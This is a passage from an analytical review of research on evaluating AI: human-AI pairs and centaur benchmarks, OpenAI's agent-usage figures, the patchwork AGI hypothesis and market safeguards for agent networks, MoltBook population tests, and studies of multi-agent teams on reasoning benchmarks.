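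Neither result provides much evidence about the models available now. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and was published in February 2026, after developers had released better ones. A benchmark run takes days, while a trial with people can take most of a year, so a developer that waited for such a trial before every release would have to release models far less often.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

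If some people work better with AI than others, an evaluator needs to know whether they are simply the people who were better to begin with. Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of a correct answer, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. In simplified form, the model is

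alone: log-odds = *θ* − *d*

with AI: log-odds = *κ* + *b* − *d*

where *d* is the question's difficulty and *b* is the average help that the AI gives. Each person has two abilities, *θ* for working alone and *κ* for working with AI. If the two were really one ability, a simpler model with a single number per person would predict answers just as well. It predicted held-out answers clearly worse.

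The strength of the relationship between the two abilities is much less certain. Their correlation was 0.34, which would leave 88% of the variation in *κ* unexplained by *θ*. But most people answered only three questions alone, and random error in such short tests tends to lower the measured correlation. Among people who answered six, the correlation was 0.64, which leaves about 59% unexplained. The higher correlation is probably more accurate because the longer test measures ability better. Even so, a test of how well people work alone would miss much of the variation in how well they work with AI.

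AI also narrowed the differences between people. The variance in ability fell from 1.39 when people worked alone to 0.58 when they worked with AI, which Riedl and Weidmann describe as compressing the skill gap by 59%. But variance is in squared units, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance between people, fell by only about 35%. An extra unit of solo ability made less than half as much difference with AI as without it, while skill at working with AI made slightly more difference on questions the AI was good at. If this pattern holds as models improve, expertise will matter less and skill in using AI will matter more.

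The best collaborators may do more than choose well between two answers. On questions that both parties would probably get wrong alone, pairs beat the more accurate party by 4.6 percentage points. People one standard deviation above average in the part of *κ* unrelated to solo ability beat even the any-member baseline by 7.0 points, though the 95% interval, 0.2 to 13.5, barely excludes zero.

To find out what makes someone good at working with AI, Riedl and Weidmann looked for signs of theory of mind, the capacity to work out what someone else knows and wants. They had a language model rate how far each person's prompts took account of what the AI knew and could do. These ratings predicted how well people performed with AI better than they predicted how well people performed alone, much as social sensitivity predicted the c factor in human groups. The ratings also predicted the quality of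 the AI's replies, but solo ability did not. The same person got better replies on questions where their prompts showed more of this awareness.

The relationship is weak, however. The ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of *κ* unrelated to solo ability, so they account for about 5% of its variation. And because the ratings come from the prompts, a clear prompt could get both a high rating and a good reply even if its writer had given no thought to what the AI knew. Controlling for prompt length and readability made the link stronger, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, but Riedl and Weidmann accept that they can't establish cause.

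### Benchmarks for people and AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose building human-AI pairs into the benchmarks that developers compete on. They call these tests centaur evaluations, after the half-human, half-horse creature. In their design, the organisers specify who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The organisers may also keep transcripts, which help to show why a pair failed.

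The result is a function instead of a single score. For model *i*,

Y = f_i(K, L)

where Y is the pair's performance, K is the budget of tokens or computation and L is the minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the person alone, f_i(0, L), and setting L to zero gives the AI alone, f_i(K, 0). The function therefore includes both of the baselines that Vaccaro and colleagues needed. It also shows how much an extra minute of the person's time adds, compared with some extra tokens. An equal-budget baseline for a team of agents can add up everyone's tokens, but there is no natural exchange rate between tokens and minutes, so this design reports them separately.

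The ranking of models would then depend on how much human time is available. One model might be best when nobody has time to help it, and another when an expert can spend an hour on the task. This would complicate leaderboards, but buyers do differ in how much of their employees' time they can spare.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with software. Participants would fix real problems from open-source projects in four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. The organisers would record the number of problems solved, the time taken, and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI. They would also test the participants without AI before and after, to see whether they had learned anything.

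To limit the cost, Kulveit and colleagues would keep ordinary benchmarks for basic screening, make quick comparisons using AI models that imitate users, and test with real participants only when a system is close to release. The imitation users are the weakest part of this plan because they probably show less fatigue, bias and variety than real people. If they are also better than real people at getting good work out of a model, tests that rely on them would miss the problem that the novices had.

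Both proposals have a political aim as well as a scientific one. The political argument is that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so testing AI paired with a person, rather than alone, would encourage them to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Measuring what these pairs can do could still be useful even if that forecast is wrong.

### An AI that helps a group without knowing the answer

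An AI can also improve a group's decision without proposing one. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 three-person groups a hiring decision to make in an online chat. All three members knew some of the same facts about the three candidates, and each also knew some that the others didn't. Each member's own facts favoured a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by combining what they knew.

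A third of the groups had no help. In another third, an AI facilitator sent messages to the whole group, and in the rest it messaged each member privately. After each new chat message, a model judged whether it would help to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. The facilitator was given only the conversation, not the candidates' ratings.

Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed unanimously on the right candidate. With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%). The odds of success were 2.7 times as high with a facilitator (95% interval 1.15 to 6.28).

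Some of this improvement may reflect more agreement rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously for some candidate. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 in groups without help. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, not significantly more than groups without help, yet they succeeded as often as groups with a shared facilitator.

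If someone had tested the facilitator alone on the same decision, it could only have guessed. Its contribution shows up only in the group's result, which is the kind of effect Woolley has proposed to measure. However, Córdova and colleagues did not include a single AI that could read everyone's facts. In Anthropic's test with divided evidence, a single agent given all the evidence almost always chose correctly, so such an AI might well have beaten the groups. A facilitator is more useful when people can't or won't hand over what they know, or when they have to agree with the decision and carry it out.

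### Heavy use and research output

Outside experiments, the most detailed figures on people working with AI come from OpenAI's researchers. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Until June, the agents' total working time had been less than the humans'.

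In a second report, from November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day. Emberson estimates the recent growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

All of these figures measure what goes into the research. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a researcher's, 3.1 agent-days for each human day would mean about four times the output. OpenAI claims nothing close to that and expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of activity. In a forum comment on the November charts, Grendel1209 (2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*) notes that token use had risen about tenfold since July and lines of code had followed a similar trend, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

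The number of experiments is a better measure of output than the number of tokens, but still a poor one, because researchers learn much more from some experiments than from others. Lines of code are worse, because agents can write far more code than a task needs. OpenAI's computing power also grew over the period, so the company could have run more experiments without any help from agents. Nearly everyone there uses agents, so there is no comparison group. To measure output per researcher, someone would have to compare similar people doing the same work with more and less AI, as METR's pilot did on a small scale.

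The reports are more informative about how people and agents divide the work. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code for serving models. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents wrote, because people still set the priorities and judged the results.

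### The person as bottleneck

One objection to this division of labour is that the human becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 80 go on coding and experiments and 20 on deciding what to try and judging the results. If agents do their part ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, and the person's share of the time rises from 20% to 71%. Even if the agents' part took no time at all, the project would be only five times faster. Large improvements in the AI would then barely change the pair's score, and anyone relying on that score could be badly surprised when agents learned to do the last 20 hours of work as well.

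The person might also stop taking part altogether. In the meta-analysis, pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and many of the novices did worse with the models than the models could do alone. A user who notices this has a good reason to stop intervening. On this argument, human-AI teams will matter for only a few years, and evaluators should measure AI systems working without people.

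Defenders of joint tests can reply that the bottleneck is a reason to measure the pair. As long as a project needs those 20 hours, they determine how fast it goes, and a test of the agent alone would miss them. A well-designed joint test would also show when people stopped being useful, because it includes a condition with the AI alone. When f_i(K, 0) catches up with f_i(K, L), the extra human minutes add nothing. Kulveit and colleagues would also keep tests of AI alone, which they say are for answering a different question.

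The reply works better for some tasks than for others. However good the models become, people may still have a role in laboratory work because some of it must be done by hand, or in medicine because someone has to take responsibility. There is less reason to expect this for work done entirely on a computer, such as software or mathematics.

Even where people remain involved, a safety evaluator can't rely on the average human-AI pair. If an average user answers 80% of a set of questions correctly with AI, the spread that Riedl and Weidmann found implies that someone two standard deviations better would get about 95%. About one person in 44 is that far above average, so a popular model with millions of users has tens of thousands of them. A trial with a few dozen novices might include one, whose result would hardly affect the average. Evaluators could recruit experts and experienced AI users,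 and give them a strong incentive to succeed. That would bring the result closer to an upper bound, at least for systems that have a person in charge, but it would not help with agents from different firms that deal with each other unsupervised.

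## The view that general capability may first appear in a population of agents

Agents from different firms that interact may be able to do things together that none of them can do alone and that nobody has tested. Some researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first arrive this way. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. In this hypothesis, each agent has limited skills, but the agents pass work to one another so that the network as a whole can handle almost any task.

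Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call the scenario highly plausible and argue that safety research has neglected it. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) are more confident, writing in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the traditional picture of one enormous mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong". Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more than any one model. All three groups have ties to Google, and Bratton and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote both of the last two papers, so the groups' agreement is less independent than it looks.

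### How a patchwork would form

The process starts with specialisation. Even agents built on the same model differ in their tools, the data they can access and their scaffolds, and a scaffold designed for one kind of work can make an agent worse at others. Cost also favours specialists, because a firm has little reason to pay for the best model when a cheaper one does the job well enough.

Specialist agents can delegate tasks to each other. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, a coordinating agent splits up a request for a financial report. A search agent finds company filings and market news, a document-reading agent extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a coding agent analyses the trends. The coordinator combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have written alone.

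The example is weaker than it looks because these agents differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give all the tools to one agent. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the coordinated teams that did so well on financial analysis had the same tools as the single agent, so their advantage came from dividing the work, not from skills the single agent lacked.

The developer of a designed team decides who does what, but an agent in a population has to find a suitable partner, which it may never have dealt with before. It therefore needs a directory of agents and tools and a common way to make requests. Two standards already provide part of this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data sources, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate with each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards could matter as much as improvements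 in the agents themselves.

Payment would give agents a reason to help strangers. An agent that lacked a skill could buy it from another, and agents could tell from prices which skills were scarce. No agent would need an overview of the whole network, so a central coordinator might not be necessary.

All this depends on transaction costs, the trouble and expense of finding a partner, agreeing on the work and checking the result. While these costs are high, agents will trade little and the network will stay sparse. Firms may also take years to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. But if common standards bring these costs close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

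*How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) makes a similar distinction between what agents can do and how well they work together. In a note on the essay, Imas calls these competence and coordination, and says that most benchmarks don't yet measure coordination. The cost of coordinating people limits how large a firm can usefully grow, an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. Imas expects that agents that cooperate well enough will exceed that limit.

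The agents' skills must also be complementary, which is harder to achieve if the agents are copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that they may be copies, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies also have the same gaps and make the same mistakes, so they can complement each other only through differences in their tools, data and scaffolds.

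### Why a release test would miss it

*Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (Bullard, 2025) describes such groups with coalitional skill games, in which agents with different skills team up for tasks that need several skills. A simple version shows how a network could become capable without any change in its members.

Suppose a job requires five skills, and each of five agents has a 60% chance of having any given skill, independently of the others. The probability that a given agent can do the whole job is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The probability that every skill is present somewhere in the network is (1 − 0.4⁵)⁵, or about 95%. To use those skills, the network has to make five successful handoffs, each of which requires finding the right agent, explaining the work and getting a usable result back.

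| Reliability of each handoff | Jobs the network completes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 99% | 90% |

The network does worse than one agent working alone when handoffs are unreliable, but completes most jobs when they are good, even though the agents' skills haven't changed. A release test of any of these agents would give about 8% in all three cases. If the five agents were identical copies with identical tools, the network could not do better than 8%, however good the handoffs were.

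A developer tests a model before release, but the handoffs between agents improve after release, outside the developer's control. The improvement might be gradual, as more firms adopt a standard, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think a patchwork AGI may have no "clear moment of arrival".

Under this proposal, evaluators would follow coalitions of agents as well as individuals. They would track the hardest tasks the best coalitions can do and how often new collaborations lead to new abilities. They would also search records of agents' interactions for stable groups that exchange a lot of information. The sign of a patchwork AGI would be a network that routinely solves problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general.

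That criterion is hard to apply because an evaluator would have to give each problem to every member, ideally with the whole network's budget, while members join and leave. The search for stable groups would take less work, but it would also identify ordinary arrangements, such as a payment service and its regular customers.

Agents in the network might also hire people for physical work or expert advice. This complicates the definition, because a network with enough people can already do anything people can do. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work while people did only narrow tasks.

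As a safeguard, they propose that agents trade inside a controlled market. Each agent would have a verified identity tied to a legal owner and would put down a deposit before doing risky work. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if activity rose suspiciously fast. They would also add safety standards for individual agents, continuous monitoring by people and software, and outside rules on liability and insurance. They suggest that such a system might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than they can interpret a model's internal workings.

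This would work only if someone ran the market, but the hypothesis is mainly about unplanned networks. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which Tomašev and colleagues build on, classifies agent economies by whether someone designed them and how freely they connect to the human economy. It treats an unplanned, fully open economy as the default. Agents would then take part in ordinary commerce, where no one has complete records or the power to pause everything.

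### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

The idea dates from when most AI systems did only one task. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general AI could be a large collection of services instead of a single agent.

A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about history and chemistry, but it would take in one text, return another and stop. Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a space, with each service as a tile covering part of it. When a request fell into a gap, other services would develop a new one to cover it. He argued that a collection able to extend itself this way would already be general AI. At the 2018 EA Global conference, he said that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services takes the place of "general" in AGI.

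In the more familiar picture, one agent has a goal, learns from its own experience and may rewrite itself to pursue the goal better. Drexler separated these functions. Developers would train each service on pooled data and release it as a stable product, and any acceleration in progress would come from automating research and development. The services wouldn't need a common goal. A client could check one service's plan by asking another to criticise it, or by taking the same request to a competitor, but neither would be a real check if all the services were parts of one agent.

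Tomašev and colleagues keep Drexler's division of labour but find it less reassuring. Drexler presented services as a safer route to powerful AI, though he accepted that dangerous agent-like behaviour could emerge from them unintentionally. In the patchwork, the parts are agents that can choose whom to work with, and they may combine into a system with general capability before anyone notices.

Some of Drexler's evidence is weaker now than when he wrote. He thought it would be surprising if one network architecture were best at playing Go, recognising faces and translating French, and he found it hard to imagine a single system generalising over the full range of human knowledge. General-purpose language models now use one network to answer questions in law, medicine and programming. They aren't necessarily the best possible system for each task, but they don't have to be in order to be general.

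Drexler also cited a translation system that had learned to send sentence fragments to different "expert" subnetworks from a pool of thousands. Many large language models now use a similar design. He may therefore have been right that specialisation helps, but developers can put the specialists inside one model, where an ordinary release test covers them all.

It is also debatable whether a collection of specialists counts as general. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that it does, because human experts also rely mostly on large stores of patterns from their own fields. But people can move into a new field, while a fixed collection is limited to what its specialists can already do, alone or in combination. Drexler's argument is stronger on this point because his collection includes services that develop new services.

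### A test on two million agents

The most direct evidence about large populations comes from MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million members. Its agents run on software called OpenClaw, which gives them a memory and has them browse, post and reply in a loop. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used MoltBook to examine whether collective intelligence appears by itself when enough agents can talk to each other. To count as collectively intelligent, the group had to do strictly better than its best member.

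Li and colleagues introduced agents that looked like ordinary members but posted prepared tasks with known answers. These agents did not guide the discussion that followed. The tasks had three levels:

- **Joint reasoning:** 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields.
- **Combining information:** 103 school mathematics problems with the necessary facts spread over several comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, while separate comments gave the number of games a year and the points per game.
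- **Basic interaction:** 50 counting games, in which an agent only had to read the latest number and reply with the next one.

Most posts received no replies at all.

| Level | Posts without a reply | Results where agents replied |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 98.4% | 4 of 35 questions had a correct comment |
| Combining information | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempted solutions were correct |
| Basic interaction | 70% | 6 of 17 replies continued the count correctly |

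The right answer appeared in at least one comment for 0.19% of the exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 15.7%, and GPT-5.2 alone scored 7.0%. Li and colleagues had switched off both models' extended reasoning, so these scores probably understate what a single agent could do and how far the population fell short of it.

The lack of comments explains most of this gap, but the discussions that took place were also poor. Somebody posted the right answer in four of the 35 threads with comments, and the discussion as a whole reached it in three. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working alone, answered 15 of the same 35 questions correctly. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many offered only praise or general interest.

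Li and colleagues also checked whether the discussions contained useful hints. They removed comments that stated an answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. Even the improvements may be noise. GPT-5.2 gained 5.7 percentage points from reading the discussions, but its scores in two runs without them differed by the same amount.

The pattern held across the platform as well as in the planted posts. Popular posts attracted more agents, but these agents rarely replied to each other. Even among the most popular posts, the average thread was only 1.5 replies deep.

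This is good evidence that large numbers of agents and a way to communicate are not enough to produce collective intelligence. It is much weaker evidence against the patchwork hypothesis, because MoltBook lacks most of the conditions that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Its agents weren't paid for correct answers and had no common task or directory for finding an expert. Ignoring a stranger's counting game may be sensible, and some posts may never have reached an agent that would have answered. People also ignore most posts on social networks. Without a human comparison, it is hard to know how unusual the lack of replies was.

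The school mathematics results are the most encouraging for the hypothesis, because the agents that tried to combine scattered facts nearly always succeeded. But there were only 12 attempts, on easy problems, by agents that had chosen to take part.

*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes an experiment which suggests that participation is not the only obstacle, so payment alone might not be enough. In the experiment, 25 agents each controlled a small square of a shared digital canvas. All of them could see the whole canvas, and the researchers prompted them in every round to do something together. Each agent drew an elaborate pattern and gave a sophisticated explanation of it, but the canvas as a whole remained a collage of unrelated pictures. The researchers had hoped for the shared shapes that emerge when people play the same game. But the instruction was vague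 and the agents had no score to improve, so the experiment is weak evidence about how agents would behave with a clear common task.

Designers can supply much of what MoltBook lacks. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that a variety of agents is useful only with suitable institutions, and describes a research group in which a lead agent assigns coding, reading and data analysis to specialists. Organised teams of this kind can do well, as the finance results show. But somebody has chosen the team's members and goal, and could test the whole team before using it. Testing the hypothesis requires a population between these two cases, in which agents have reasons to cooperate but nobody has designed the result. A more relevant test would repeat the three levels in a market that paid agents for correct answers.

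### Whether a general model arrives first

A single model may become general before any network does, in which case AGI would not require a patchwork. The evidence for this has grown since December 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues set out their hypothesis and noted that most models had time horizons of under three hours on software tasks. By mid-2026, the lowest of METR's rough estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games with its developer's adapter.

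Some industry leaders think the general model is already here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test. Tomašev and colleagues require a general system to be able to do any task that people routinely do, so a high score on games isn't enough by their standard.

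Better models weaken the case for a patchwork even if they are not fully general. If each agent in the five-skill example had any given skill with a probability of 98% instead of 60%, one agent could do 90% of the jobs alone, as many as the original network managed with nearly perfect handoffs. The economist Noah Smith made a looser version of this point when he published Naam's article on agent swarms on his blog, saying he wasn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so quickly.

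The argument from cost doesn't support the hypothesis. Firms may well keep using cheap specialists, as Tomašev and colleagues expect. But if they choose specialists only to save money on work that a general model could also do, then a general model already exists. The patchwork can come first only if the specialists do things that no single available model can.

General capability could still appear first in a network of agents, because the best models remain uneven. OpenAI's agents, for example, are far better at checking training runs than at writing code for serving models. A network could fill such a gap if another of its agents had the missing skill. But the leading models' correlated errors suggest that they may often be weak at the same tasks, and a network of them would then be weak at those tasks too.

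Imas sees further support in how little the economy has changed despite rapid progress in what individual agents can do. He thinks this is partly because transforming the economy depends on how agents work within organisations. This fits the view that coordination is what's missing, but slow adoption, regulation or unreliable agents could explain the limited change equally well. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations shows that thousands of agents can achieve something remarkable together, but OpenAI organised them for that purpose, so it isn't an example of a population becoming capable without planning.

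Other researchers expect populations to matter mainly after AGI. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical approaches and AI that improves itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also describes general agents combining into automated companies with abilities beyond those of any member. On this view, evaluators would still need to test populations, but for superhuman ability in groups whose members were already general. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open how much more intelligent a group of near-identical language models can become than its members. If the gain is small, Naam's doubts about swarms would also apply to copies of a general model.

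## Can a team solve what none of its members can?

Researchers can have each member of a small team attempt every problem alone, which makes it easier than in an open population to check whether the group can solve problems that none of its members can. Two Stanford-led groups with four authors in common did this in 2026 and seem to have reached opposite answers. In February, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026) reported that teams of agents failed to match their best member. In September, *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun et al., 2026) described a team that solved problems none of its members had solved.

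### Teams that talk freely

The teams in the February study had four agents and no assigned roles. Each agent answered alone, then all four discussed the problem for four rounds and voted.

Some of the tasks came from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. Its error is the total number of places by which its ranking differs from NASA's. Lost at Sea works the same way, but the scenario is a fire on a yacht. In a third task, the team ranks four candidates for student president. Pappu and colleagues made one agent an expert by giving it the information behind the correct ranking. They told some teams who the expert was and left other teams to work it out.

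This design splits a team's shortfall into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when it learns who the expert is. The leveraging gap is how far the informed team still falls short of the expert working alone. The table gives average errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Team not told | Team told | Expert alone | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
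| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Knowing who the expert was closed only about one point of a ten-point gap on Lost at Sea, none of the gap on Moon Survival, and nearly half the gap on the student election. The last column shows that four experts who talked to each other did about as well as one expert alone. The shortfall therefore arose when experts had to work with non-experts, and not because discussion itself degrades what the agents know.

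The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their expert because members compromised instead of deferring. In one Moon Survival discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in suits that control their own temperature. Another agent called these valid points, then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more fell further short of their expert (*r* = 0.55 on Moon Survival and 0.69 on the student election), while teams whose members deferred more did better. The pattern on Lost at Sea was similar but not statistically significant. Teams may also compromise more when their expert argues badly, so these correlations don't prove that compromising caused the shortfall.

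Averaging would also explain why larger teams did worse. If an expert correctly ranks an item 14th and three others rank it 6th, the average is 8th. With seven others, the average is 7th, further from the correct rank. Averaging dilutes a bad member's influence in the same way, and one agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

The agents in these tasks were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small and now old. They could defer to the expert when told to. An automatic search for better prompts produced an instruction telling the other agents to copy the expert exactly. This cut the error on Moon Survival from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert, but it left the team no reason to hold a discussion.

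The study also tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. In these tests, the expert changed from question to question.

| Benchmark | Best member | Team not told | Team told | Any member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
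| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

In the study's table, teams that did not know who the expert was scored between 0.5 and 10.5 points below their strongest single member. On four of the five benchmarks the gap was two points or less, which is too small to distinguish from a tie with 100 questions. The table doesn't support the study's best-known result, that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member even when they knew who the expert was. Those percentages compare the teams that did not know the expert with the any-member baseline. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the teams scored 28% and the baseline was 47.5%, a relative difference of 41.1%.

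Teams that were told which member was the expert beat their best member on four benchmarks. However, the researchers chose the expert for each question by checking which members had answered correctly, which is information a real team would not have. A team that always copied the expert's answer would therefore have reached the any-member baseline. The informed teams fell 3.7% to 24.2% short of it, so they sometimes settled on a wrong answer even after being told which member to trust.

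### Learning how to work together

The September team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The members' initial routine was to answer separately, debate for two rounds and take a majority vote. The team then used 15 problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, to find better ways of working.

Pappu and colleagues call each way of working a strategy. A strategy is a list of phases, with instructions about who takes part in each, for how many rounds, in what role, and whether the other members receive a summary. It contains nothing specific to the problem.

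After the team attempted a training problem, o3-mini read the transcripts, looked for what had gone wrong and proposed up to three changes to the strategy. It did this for six rounds on each problem. When the team solved a problem with a new strategy, it tried that strategy on five others to see whether it worked more generally. A separate copy of o3-mini rejected any strategy that included answers or hints about a particular problem. From the rest, the researchers selected ten that complemented each other on the training problems, and made no further changes.

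Some of the strategies reflect what o3-mini had learned about its teammates. DeepSeek-V3's derivations sometimes covered cases that the others missed, but they also contained errors. In one strategy, DeepSeek-V3 therefore provides its full derivation, but only the other two models recalculate the disputed steps.

On a new problem, the team runs all ten strategies and produces up to ten candidate solutions, each with a short written justification. o3-mini then acts as judge and must look for specific errors in the justifications without solving the problem itself.

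| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best member | 64.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 26.3 | 71.1 | 48.8 |
| One model, equal budget | 74.0 | 43.3 | 68.5 | 39.4 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
| Any member | 73.3 | 51.1 | 57.8 | 36.4 | 76.6 | 59.0 |
| Team | 84.7 | 60.8 | 71.2 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 66.7 |

The team had not trained on the problems in the AIME 2024 column, and HMMT is a harder mathematics competition. The team beat the any-member baseline on all five tests, by an average of 7.7 points. If that baseline is fair, the team must have found some answers that none of its members had.

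One such answer was to a problem from HMMT 2026. In essence, the problem starts with the whole numbers from 1 to 2,100 and repeatedly replaces two of them with their greatest common divisor and least common multiple. The question is how many divisors the 2,026th smallest number has at the end.

All three members began with wrong answers, but o3-mini had found the main idea. For any prime, the greatest common divisor takes the lower of the two numbers' powers and the least common multiple takes the higher. The replacements therefore rearrange the powers without changing them. In the final list each number divides the next, so the 2,026th number has the 2,026th smallest power of every prime. Among the numbers up to 2,100, 2,009 are not multiples of 23, so the 2,026th smallest power of 23 is 1. For 29 the count is 2,028, so the power is 0. Doing this for every prime gives

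2⁴ × 3³ × 5² × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 × 23

To count the divisors, one adds 1 to each power and multiplies the results. o3-mini counted five primes with a power of 1, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁵ = 1,920. DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count to six, which gives the correct answer, 3,840. Claude Sonnet 4 then checked the powers of 2, 3 and 5, and o3-mini wrote up the corrected solution.

The members produced this answer together, but the correction was small. o3-mini had done almost all the reasoning and had miscounted a list it had written. It might well have got the answer right on a second attempt.

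### Whether the members could have solved the problems alone

The any-member baseline appears to count one answer from each member. The team had up to ten runs at each problem, and each run began with one fresh attempt by each of the three members, so the team could draw on up to 30 solo attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, three attempts find a solution 27% of the time and 30 attempts find one 96% of the time. The team could therefore easily appear to have created an answer that its members could have found without any discussion.

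In one respect, the comparison favours the any-member baseline, which assumes perfect selection, while the team had to choose among its candidates and often chose badly. The team got 66.7% of the problems right, although at least one candidate was correct on 75.2%. But Pappu and colleagues don't report an any-member score for 30 attempts, the figure needed to settle the comparison.

In the equal-budget comparison, o3-mini played every role in every strategy by itself, using about as much computation as the team. It still beat the any-member baseline on three of the five tests, so a score above that baseline doesn't prove that an exchange between different agents produced the solution. On HMMT, the source of the jointly repaired answer, o3-mini alone scored the same as the team.

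Averaged over the five tests, the team still beat o3-mini at equal budget by eight points. Conversation between agents doesn't seem to explain this alone, because three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies averaged only 56.0%, less than one copy filling all the roles. The advantage more likely came from having three different models. This is consistent with the data processing argument, since each model brings knowledge from its own training. Different models might help by correcting each other's reasoning, or just by giving the judge a wider choice of answers. Separating these two effects would require giving the same judge 30 independent answers collected from the three models.

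The effect of the learning is also hard to isolate. The starting routine scored 54.1% on the five tests, already better than the best member, with only one run per problem. The trained team had ten runs and a judge. Some of its 12.6-point improvement must be due to the extra attempts, but nobody has measured how much.

The choice of models also limits the result. Pappu and colleagues reasonably used older models, because stronger ones already score close to the maximum on several of these tests and would have had little room to improve. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 probably make far fewer of the slips that the team corrected, and we can't tell from the study whether a team of such models would gain as much on problems that are hard for them. The tests are also small. AIME sets 30 problems a year, so only 15 problems from 2024 were left after training, and each was worth nearly seven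 percentage points.

These doubts also narrow the conflict between the two studies. The February teams used one discussion and a vote, and roughly matched their best member on most benchmarks. With a similar routine, the September team did a little better than its best member. It did much better after three changes made at once: learned strategies, more attempts and a judge.

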